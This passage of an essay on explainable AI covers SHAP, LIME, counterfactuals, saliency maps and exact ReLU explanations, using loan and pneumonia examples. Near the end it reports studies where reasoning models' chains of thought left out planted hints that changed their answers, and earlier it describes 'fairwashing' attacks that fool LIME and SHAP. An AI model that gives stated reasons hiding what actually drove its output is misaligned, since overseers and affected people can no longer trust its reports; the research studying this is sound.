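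Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat a model's inputs as the participants. Let F be the set of all inputs and S a subset without input i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a baseline, which is a reference case or population. The Shapley value of input i is:

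φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is the change in the output when input i takes the applicant's value. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley values add up to v(F) − v(∅), the applicant's output minus the baseline's.

Suppose a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the baseline is an applicant with none of the three problems. The problems can be added in six orders. In the two orders that begin with low income, the second problem added turns the approval into a refusal. In the other four, the approval becomes a refusal when low income is added. Low income therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and the debt and the missed payment get 1/6 each.

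Now suppose that the baseline is a population in which 90 per cent of people have low incomes, 10 per cent have high debt and 10 per cent have missed a payment, all independently. The average output for each subset of the applicant's values is:

| Inputs with the applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.171 |
| L | 0.19 |
| H, or M | 0.9 |
| H and M | 0.9 |
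| L and H, or L and M | 1 |
| L, H and M | 1 |

The formula then gives:

- φ for low income = 1/3 × (0.19 − 0.171) + 1/6 × (1 − 0.9) + 1/6 × (1 − 0.9) + 1/3 × (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.07
- φ for high debt = 1/3 × (0.9 − 0.171) + 1/6 × (1 − 0.19) + 1/6 × (0.9 − 0.9) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) ≈ 0.38

The missed payment also gets about 0.38. The ranking has reversed, although the applicant and the model are exactly the same as before. If only 10 per cent of the population had low incomes, it would reverse again:

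| Baseline | Low income | High debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant with none of the problems | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Population with 90% low income, 10% high debt, 10% missed payment | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Population with 10% of each | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

All three rows are correct. The first explains why the model refused her but would have approved someone with a clean record, and the second explains why it refused her but approves most people in a population where low incomes are normal. "The input most responsible" has no definite meaning in SHAP until someone states the baseline, so a lender who chooses the baseline after seeing the results can choose which input is reported as most responsible.

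Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions and the baseline output add up to the model's output, absent inputs get zero, and an input's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the input's contribution stays the same or grows. This result holds only after the analyst has decided what to put in place of an absent input, so it does not help anyone choose between the rows of the table.

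When inputs are correlated, we must also choose how to draw the absent ones. The calculations above draw them independently, which Lundberg and Lee treat as an optional simplification. Their own definition uses conditional averages, so knowing an applicant's income also changes the likely values of her other inputs. This avoids unrealistic combinations. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, citing earlier work in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), note that it can give credit to inputs the model ignores. If the lender passed the postcode to a model that ignored it, the postcode could still get a positive score because people there tend to have low incomes. An explanation based on that score would fail the first condition.

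Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating the model on every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead estimates the values by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but it weights the samples so that the coefficients converge to the Shapley values.

### Counterfactual search: two correct answers

Counterfactual search starts from the outcome the applicant wanted. The analyst looks for the record closest to hers that the model would approve, and reports how the two differ. Wachter and others proposed this form of explanation in 2017. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, note that the approach does not change the opaque model.

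For the refused applicant, the search has two correct answers:

- Raise her income enough to make L false.
- Clear both the debt and the missed payment.

Neither answer contains an unnecessary change. A search that minimises the number of changed entries would return only the income. A search that minimises effort might return the debt and the missed payment, if she has savings and the missed payment is about to drop off her record. The definition of "close" therefore affects the answer, much as the baseline does in SHAP.

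Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the changed record, but they can't check LIME coefficients or SHAP values this way. A true counterfactual can still leave out responsible inputs. If the lender mentions only the applicant's income, she does not learn that her debt and missed payment also mattered. To meet the first condition, the lender should report every set of changes that leads to approval and contains no unnecessary change. She has two such sets, one that changes her income and one that changes both her debt and her missed payment.

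Incomplete lists matter most when someone suspects discrimination. Mei and colleagues observe that a counterfactual based on a protected characteristic would make discrimination obvious, while one based on poor credit history would make a refusal look reasonably sound. Only the first inference is safe, because the search could have stopped before it tried changing every input. If changing an applicant's credit history leads to approval, her race may still have made a difference too.

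### Heat maps: marking the parts of an image

LIME can produce a heat map, or saliency map, by switching patches of an image off. Many other methods use gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel becomes slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. Three common versions are:

- **Plain gradient.** The software colours each pixel by its gradient. If the model's confidence has already levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even for pixels that were essential.
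- **SmoothGrad.** The software adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients.
- **Integrated Gradients.** The analyst picks a baseline image, often an entirely black one, and the software moves from it to the real image in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values. The results add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images.

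Integrated Gradients' results also depend on the baseline. If a pixel is black in both the input image and the baseline, the difference is zero, so the method gives that pixel a score of zero, even if the model recognises a bird by its black wing.

Some influences are not located in any particular part of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The whole image is responsible for that label, so a map that highlights some patches over others cannot show this influence.

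### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers couldn't be compared between methods. They wanted the methods to agree on which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input counted for or against the outcome. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy had a positive contribution in one explanation and a negative one in another.

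Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used four datasets:

- **Criminal records.** These covered 4,937 defendants and seven inputs. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that they tended to put the inputs in opposite orders.
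- **Loan applications.** These covered 1,000 people and 20 inputs. Disagreement was generally stronger than for the criminal records, possibly because there were more inputs to put in order.
- **News articles.** Most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.
- **Photographs.** LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. At the level of pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, which is practically none.

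Sampling noise cannot explain most of this disagreement, because the researchers raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing noticeably. For the criminal records, they calculated exact Shapley values from all 128 subsets. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. A plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while Integrated Gradients divides the difference from a baseline among the inputs. As the loan example shows, two correct calculations can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Disagreement therefore does not prove that any particular method is wrong, but it makes a list of top inputs hard to interpret without knowing the method and baseline.

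In another study, 25 participants from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. When the explanations disagreed, participants who chose between them often favoured the same methods, choosing Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of cases and gradients multiplied by the input in only 7 per cent. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition.

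In the paper, 12 of the 14 practitioners who had met disagreements between explanations at work (86 per cent) used arbitrary heuristics or did not know how to resolve them. Seven had personal rules, five had no clear method, and the other two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The sample is small, but the reliance on intuition is a problem for the first condition because it favours the explanation people already expected.

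*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way of training models that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. Greater agreement may help someone who uses explanations as one signal among several when checking a model, but it does not establish which inputs were responsible, since two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

### Tests with randomised weights

A convincing heat map can be unrelated to the model. For example, an edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using the classifier, yet the outlines can look like evidence that the classifier used the right parts of the image.

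In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They replace the trained model's weights with random ones, either in all layers at once, in one layer after another, or in a single layer while the rest stay intact, and compare the heat maps before and after. Since the weights contain what the model has learned, an explanation of its behaviour should change when they do. In the simple model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are w₁ and w₂, so new weights give a new explanation.

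A second test compares a normally trained model with one trained on the same images with shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that some methods were independent of both the weights and the training data. It names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two gradient-based methods that had done well on other measures.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges this use of the tests because it found that their results depend on the images. It uses tasks in which an image contains several objects but only one determines the correct label, so researchers know roughly what a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, highlighting the relevant object and producing clearly different maps for a random model. Plain gradients also passed. The earlier failures may therefore reflect the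 test images as well as the methods.

Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier designed to produce a heat map of patches. After the weights were randomised, the maps had little similarity to the originals, and the researchers conclude that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test shows only that the maps depend on what the model has learned, because maps could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong patches.

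### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other feature attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If a model only adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

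Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her chance of approval. If income is the model's only input, completeness fixes its attribution as the output at her income minus the average output for the baseline population. Two models can match on both quantities even if, near her income, one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Her income then has the same attribution in both models, so she cannot tell from the attribution whether a higher income would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with more inputs.

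The theorem covers any procedure that uses the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a case, such as whether the output rises or falls with income. Sensitivity is the procedure's worst-case chance of being right when one hypothesis is true, and specificity is its worst-case chance when the other is true. Random guessing achieves specificity = 1 − sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity for complete and linear methods, so the procedure has no better guarantee than guessing.

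The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously, although it would also work for inputs with more than a few distinct values. The baseline must include some values outside the range in question, and the family of possible models must include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do. The proof doesn't cover the lender's three yes/no inputs. It also doesn't cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

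A worst-case theorem does not show whether the methods work on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and examined 20 cases, varying one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They checked whether the attributions could predict whether increasing or decreasing the input would raise the output, and whether the output would vary more with that input than with 80 per cent of the others.

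SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but not reliably. On images, all the methods were comparable to guessing, though these experiments treated each pixel as a separate input, so they are weaker evidence about maps of larger patches. The results are still strong evidence against using a SHAP score as advice about what to change.

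The question can still be answered. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating it precisely and running the model on enough altered inputs. They assume that the output never changes faster than the input. Their formula then implies that if changing one input by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent, five random runs have a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting it. For ten inputs at once, they estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed.

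### Deliberate deception

All these tests assume that the model's owner wants an accurate explanation. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to deliberate attacks, including "fairwashing", or making a biased model look fair. Both methods rely on the model's outputs for artificial records, many of which would not describe a real applicant. A lender who could recognise such records could make the model produce harmless outputs for them and discriminatory outputs for real people. A regulator should therefore also rerun real applications with small, realistic changes, and make sure that the lender uses the same model for actual decisions.

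### Exact explanations for some networks

More recent research offers formal guarantees for certain networks. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, derive explanations directly from a network instead of fitting a simpler model to it. In a ReLU network, each internal unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. A unit is "on" if its output is above zero. As long as the same units are on, the entire network is a single linear function. The possible inputs therefore fall into regions with flat boundaries, and a set of linear inequalities describes each region exactly.

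To explain an output of the network, the algorithm runs the case and records which units are on. It lists the inequalities that define the region of inputs where the same units are on, adds the conditions under which the actual output beats the alternatives, and removes every inequality that the others imply.

A network with one internal unit can show this for the loan. The unit outputs max(2L + H + M − 2, 0), where true counts as 1 and false as 0, and the network refuses the loan if the result is above 0.5. This gives the same decisions as L ∧ (H ∨ M) for all eight records. For the refused applicant, the unit is on, so 2L + H + M > 2. Refusal requires 2L + H + M > 2.5, which makes the first inequality redundant, so the explanation is just 2L + H + M > 2.5. Her total is 4. If she cleared the debt, it would fall to 3 and she would still be refused. Raising her income, or clearing both other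 problems, would bring it down to 2 and lead to approval.

To explain why the network did not give some other output, the algorithm first checks whether that output is possible in the same region. If not, it switches units on or off in the pattern, starting with one at a time, until it finds a region where the output is possible. It then reports the inequalities that separate the two regions.

These explanations are exact, but they quickly become unwieldy. A "why" explanation can contain an inequality for every unit in the network, and each inequality can involve every input. In the worst case, a "why not" search must examine 2ⁿ regions for a network of n units, though Woods and colleagues expect it to finish much sooner in practice. The method works only for networks of linear layers and ReLU units, and it suits control systems with few inputs better than images or text. Woods and colleagues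 present it as a theoretical demonstration and have not tested it with users. A "why" explanation also describes only one region, and other regions may lead to the same output for different reasons.

### Which methods meet the first condition?

None of the four common methods meets the first condition automatically. The explainer has to state the choices behind the result and check it against the model:

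| Method | What to state | What to check | Does it meet the first condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | How parts switch off, how quickly the weights fall, and how many inputs the explanation may use | Fit on the altered copies, and agreement between repeated runs | Yes, for a single case near which a linear model fits well |
| SHAP | The baseline and the treatment of correlated inputs | Whether other reasonable baselines give the same ranking | Yes, as an account of the difference from that baseline, but not as advice on what to change |
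| Counterfactual search | The desired outcome and the definition of closeness | A rerun of each changed record, and a search for other smallest sets | Yes, if the explanation includes every smallest set of changes |
| Heat maps | The baseline image, if there is one, and the size of the parts | Randomisation tests, and reruns with the highlighted parts altered | Not from the map alone |
| Exact ReLU explanations | The alternative outcome, for a "why not" question | That the software running the decisions matches the network analysed | Yes, for small networks with inputs that people can name |

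SHAP values and LIME coefficients are not probabilities, so Da Silva's phrase "most likely" needs separate evidence. A SHAP value of 0.38 for debt is a share of a difference between outputs, not a 38 per cent chance that debt was responsible. Woods and colleagues describe a 2024 technique that comes closer, PICE-Fast, which gives approximate counterfactual explanations of ReLU networks with a lower bound on the probability that they are accurate. For most models, the explainer has to judge that probability from checks such as those in the table. For the lender's three inputs, eight runs of the model would show which were responsible.

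## What makes a reason plausible, and is plausibility enough?

Knowing that the applicant's low income, high debt and missed payment were responsible for her refusal doesn't tell anyone why a model would count a missed payment against a borrower. The minimalist account's second condition asks for plausible reasons for this, which could mean an answer to any of these questions:

- Why did training give it weight? Perhaps borrowers in the lender's old records who had missed a payment defaulted more often than the others. This would be a training reason.
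- Why does it go together with default in the world? Perhaps people miss payments when money is short, and for many of them it stays short. This would be a real-world reason.
- Why should a lender count it? Perhaps it is fair to judge borrowers by how they handled earlier debts. This would be a justifying reason.

An input can have one of these kinds of reason without the others. Suppose a factory closes and many people in its postcode default on their loans. A model trained on those loans, with postcodes as an input, will count the postcode against later applicants. This gives the postcode a training reason, and the closure is a real-world reason. Neither justifies refusing a resident who never worked at the factory and has a secure job. Da Silva's wording leaves open which of the three is meant.

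### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Babic and colleagues apply to AI a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result, which is less trouble than going to his doctor. This motivating reason explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

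Babic and colleagues argue that an effective explanation has to supply motivating reasons, and that post hoc tools such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to supply these but provide normative reasons at most. In their example, a model places a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney. Tom wants to know what put him there, but LIME's coefficients come from a simple stand-in model, which didn't rank him. The coefficients don't justify his place either, because fitting a line to a model's outputs doesn't reliably identify what is morally relevant. To justify his place, someone would have to discuss how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how long he could expect to live afterwards and whether his race played any part.

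This argument goes too far about which inputs mattered, because the lender can test those by rerunning the applicant's record, without relying on a second model. But it is right about the second condition. LIME and SHAP output numbers, and somebody then has to find reasons for them. Software also has no readily discernible motives, as Babic and colleagues point out, so a training reason is probably the closest thing to a motivating reason anyone could give.

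Researchers disagree about whether a justifying reason must also be the one that drove the decision. Babic and colleagues think it need not be. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't try to find out what actually led to her decision. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, takes the opposite view in the case of loans. If the lender tells an applicant that her income was too low and that this indicates a risk of default, her income must be what drove the decision. Otherwise the lender has not respected her right to an explanation, however sensible the reason sounds.

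Fleisher's argument seems stronger. Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal court, and it is hard to see why evidence that a postcode drove the refusal should matter less to the applicant. If Fleisher is right, nobody can give her a proper justifying reason before meeting the first condition.

### A model that learned that asthma is good for you

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned rules that people could read. According to one of these rules, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general, although doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor.

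Neural networks made the most accurate predictions in that project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. Although they knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns, for example about pregnant women, that nobody would be able to find.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that is both accurate and readable. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86 per cent) died, and described each patient with 46 inputs. The model has the form:

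log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a graph that converts one input, such as age, into a number of points, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. The model adds up the points from 46 single inputs and 10 pairs, and each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. On 4,352 patients kept out of training, it did slightly better than the four other methods tested, including logistic regression. It again learned the asthma pattern.

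Because the model adds its terms together, anyone can read off exactly how much asthma contributed to a patient's score. The model therefore meets the first condition without any post hoc method, and only the second is in question. The reason Caruana and colleagues give is that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

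The asthma pattern is an excellent training reason, because it was real and a model that fits the records well should find it. As a real-world reason, it holds only as long as doctors respond to asthma with intensive care. The model was meant to help decide who should get hospital care, so a hospital that followed its predictions and sent asthmatic patients home would remove the care that had protected them. The pattern is also not a justifying reason for sending them home, since asthma calls for more care.

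If the second condition requires training reasons, a physician who tells the intensive-care story has therefore met it, and has also shown that the model is dangerous. If it requires justifying reasons, then a model whose every term is open to inspection is unexplainable. That would be odd, because people understood this model's fault well enough to fix it. They could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. It makes more sense to say that the model is explainable and the input is a bad one. But then showing that a system meets the minimalist account doesn't show that it is fit to use.

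Accuracy tests would not have revealed the fault, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive care. This supports the argument in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), a reply to medical critics of explainability, that rigorous clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control. A clinical trial might well have exposed the problem, but only by sending asthmatics home.

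### Causes of the output and causes of the illness

The intensive-care story is about hospitals and patients, whereas the asthma term is part of a model, and people move between the two kinds of explanation without noticing. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub on AI in health care, gives an example. A model warns that a patient is at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an explanation tool identifies low blood pressure as the leading factor in the warning. The clinician is tempted to take this as an explanation of the patient's condition and conclude that sepsis has made the blood pressure drop.

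That may be true, but the tool has given no evidence for it. At best, it has shown only that a low reading raised the model's score. The result could be the same if blood loss or a drug had lowered the pressure. Concluding that the low blood pressure is causing the sepsis would be even worse. The software produces its warning from the reading, but in the patient the infection comes before the low pressure. A drug that raised the blood pressure might therefore stop the warning and leave the infection untreated.

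CHAI's other example is a model that detects a type of brain cancer. A tool called ReX looks for the parts of a scan that are sufficient to cause the model's classification. On one scan, it highlighted an area that largely coincided with the tumour. On another scan, also classified correctly, it highlighted the patient's eyeball, which caused the classification but obviously not the cancer. Flaws like this are common enough that researchers often digitally remove eyes and skulls from brain scans before training a model.

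This error is easy to spot because nobody will invent a reason why eyeballs cause tumours. An error involving low blood pressure is harder to spot because doctors already have a good explanation for its link to sepsis. The loan officer is in the same position. "A missed payment suggests that she has had trouble keeping up" is common sense about borrowers, and the officer could say it just as confidently about a model that had picked up the missed payment from a clerical error in the training data.

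CHAI expects health practitioners to cope with the distinction once they know about it. That may be optimistic, because the better a reason fits what people already believe, the less cause they have to check it.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For example, a program trained on explanations written by people will learn what a good explanation sounds like, but its text may have no connection to the model it is supposed to explain. Similarly, the reasons a language model gives for its output may be plausible without being faithful.

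A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because an implausible one might at least make people suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge mistakes for the model's actual reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also show that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. A tool could highlight words in a text to explain a model's answers, choosing random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, so they would do better at their task, even though every highlight would be false as a claim about what influenced the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to keep human ratings out of tests of faithfulness. People could tell whether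 an explanation was faithful only if they already understood the model, and then they would not need the explanation.

In everyday English, a plausible reason is likely enough to be true, given what we know, but in this technical literature it only has to be convincing. Da Silva's second condition makes sense only with the everyday meaning, since otherwise any fluent story would satisfy it. The asthma term was perfectly faithful but looked absurd, so a team that chose its explanations by how convincing they were would have thrown out the most important thing it had learned about the model.

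*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, arguing that convincing people is an aim of the explainer and not a property of the explanation. This seems right if "plausible" has its technical meaning of "convincing to people", but it is no objection to asking for reasons that are likely to be true.

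Faithfulness is hard to establish too. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no approximation will be perfectly faithful, because approximations leave information out. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

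### Real and false understanding

A list of influential inputs shows people what mattered, but they have to work out why themselves. Some critics think this is worse than no explanation. In a 2021 article in *Science*, which Fleisher quotes, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen argue that post hoc reasons are "not necessarily the actual reasons" behind a prediction. They say people who receive these reasons are likely to gain "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand. Babic and Cohen (2023) describe the algorithms that produce such explanations as "insincere-by-design".

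Some evidence suggests that explanations can lead people to trust AI when they shouldn't. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports that the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi worries explainable AI may make things worse in health care. Her research suggests that people see it as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. Asking users may not reveal the problem. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study that found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

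Fleisher defends post hoc methods against the charge that they only rationalise. He presents the critics as arguing that an explanation model probably gives no significant understanding, because it computes a different function from the original model and copies the original's outputs imperfectly. Fleisher accepts both premises but rejects the inference, because scientific models have the same two defects.

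The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature and quantity. Students learn something about gases from it even though it falsely assumes that the molecules have no effect on each other. A model of blood sharing among vampire bats is further from reality, because it assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it still helps explain how sharing with hungry neighbours could have evolved.

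Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher looks for three benefits that distinguish them from plain mistakes, and finds the first two in LIME as follows:

- They simplify. A person could work through LIME's linear equation with pen and paper, which is impossible for a large network.
- They flag what makes no important difference, by giving it an obviously false value such as zero. LIME greys out the parts of an image that hardly affected the classification.

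The remaining benefit is that idealisations suppress some causal patterns so that people can concentrate on the one they care about. Fleisher regards all these benefits as evidence but not proof, since a thoroughly wrong model can also be simple. The explanation model must also predict well.

His argument defeats the claim that an approximation can never produce understanding. In one of his examples, developers learned from LIME that their classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, even though LIME's linear model worked nothing like the classifier. But flagging depends on what the user knows. A physicist knows that molecules interact and roughly when it is safe to ignore this. The refused applicant doesn't know how her debt and her missed payment interact, so if LIME gives her debt a zero, it misleads her.

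Fleisher's defence also concerns the causal patterns inside a model, so it helps more with the first condition than with the second. Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty is more useful for real-world reasons, because on her view missing evidence limits understanding more than a model's complexity does. The pneumonia case fits this view well. The researchers could see every graph in the model, but they couldn't learn from the graphs why asthmatic patients had survived. They needed to know what hospitals did with those patients.

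Sometimes the evidence for a reason already exists. The model assigns low risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a waste product measured in blood tests, is below 30, and higher risk to those between 50 and 200. Doctors had long known that levels above 30 may indicate kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding. They were therefore in a much better position with this term than with the asthma term, although both are equally transparent.

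### When is a reason more than a story?

The intensive-care reason began as an informed guess. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the project team asked doctors about the asthma rule. After thinking it over, the doctors said that it was probably a true pattern and that most of the patients it covered had probably gone straight into hospital. Several kinds of evidence could support or undermine a guess like this.

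A good reason should help people predict what the model will do in new cases. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test in which people predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, without seeing the model. A reason can be tested in a similar way. If intensive care explains why asthma lowers the predicted risk, other conditions that alarm doctors should lower it too. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both did. They suspect the same cause, but call for further investigation before anyone edits the model's terms for these conditions.

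Cancer is also alarming, but it raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest, for example, that cancer drugs weaken the immune system or that patients with terminal cancer are often bedridden. Each reason is sensible on its own, but together they can explain why a serious illness lowers the risk or raises it, whichever the graph shows. Reasons that can explain either result don't predict anything, so people have to say in advance which conditions should lower the risk and then check the graph.

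A reason also needs evidence from outside the model, and it has to be better supported than rival reasons. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) mentions that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which could also explain why fewer of them died. To see why it matters which reason is right, suppose, using invented numbers, that 11 per cent of patients without asthma die and 90 per cent of patients with asthma go to intensive care.

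- If intensive care is the reason, perhaps 5 per cent of asthmatics die with it and 20 per cent without it. Overall, 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 per cent of them die.
- If early treatment is the reason, perhaps 6.5 per cent of them die whether or not they go to intensive care.

A model trained only on who had asthma and who died would learn the same asthma term in both cases. But if a hospital relied on it and kept asthmatics out of intensive care, 20 per cent would die in the first case and 6.5 per cent in the second. Finding out which reason is right requires comparing asthmatics who went to intensive care with equally ill asthmatics who did not. The pneumonia model can't show which is right, because none of its 46 inputs records intensive care or how long a patient waited before seeking help. Both reasons could also be partly true.

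The loan officer's reasons need the same check. If a missed payment suggests trouble keeping up, past borrowers who had missed a payment should have defaulted more often than others with similar incomes and debts. The lender can check this in its records without consulting the model. Such a check cannot show that counting the missed payment is fair, but the case for counting it would be weak if the connection did not exist.

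Some rival reasons are about the data rather than people. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's activity and health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They also warn that the second jump could be an artefact, and propose training the model on another sample to see whether it persists.

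The graph for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the dataset contains no patients with a recorded heart rate in that range. Whoever compiled it had apparently entered every such rate as zero. A doctor could easily think of a physiological reason for the flat section, since most of the range is normal for adults.

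## Can a large language model be explained to this standard?

A large language model will write out reasons for its own output when asked, whereas doctors had to work out for themselves why the pneumonia model treated asthma as a good sign. A large language model is a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. It writes one token at a time, running again on the longer text after each one. It generates its stated reasons the same way, so they are usually plausible but may not be faithful to how it produced the original output.

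### What counts as an element?

Suppose the lender gives a language model the applicant's whole file as text and asks it to answer "approve" or "refuse". The elements responsible for a refusal could be words in the prompt, such as the line about the missed payment in her credit record. They could be passages of the lender's policy that search software retrieved and added to the prompt. They could also be examples from the model's training data, or internal features, which are patterns of activity in the network that respond to particular concepts.

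The lender can test words and retrieved passages much as it tested L, H and M, by changing them and running the model again. But if the file mentions the missed payment in both the credit record and the applicant's covering letter, deleting either mention alone might not change the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, also warns against relying on single runs, because a model's answers and explanations can differ between runs on the same input.

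The lender therefore has to compare frequencies. If the model refuses in 95 of 100 runs on the original file, and in 40 of 100 after both mentions of the missed payment are removed, the missed payment made a refusal much more probable, which is enough to make it a cause on Lewis's account. A fall from 95 to 93 could easily be due to chance.

Training examples are harder to test because developers would have to retrain the model without them, which costs far too much to do for every refusal. Testing internal features requires methods that examine the inside of the network. A refusal letter is also harder to explain than a one-word answer because it contains hundreds of tokens, each with its own causes, and the lender has to decide which part of the letter it is explaining.

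### Experiments with planted hints

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to produce long chains of thought. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so a chain of thought can help cause the answer, while an explanation the model writes after its answer cannot.

Researchers test whether a chain of thought mentions the inputs that mattered by adding a cue to the question and measuring its influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits this design to Turpin and others, who in 2023 added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted systematically towards the suggestion, but their chains of thought didn't mention it.

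In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed account is not necessarily accurate.

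Each omission is a clear failure of the first condition, because the model gave a different answer without the hint.

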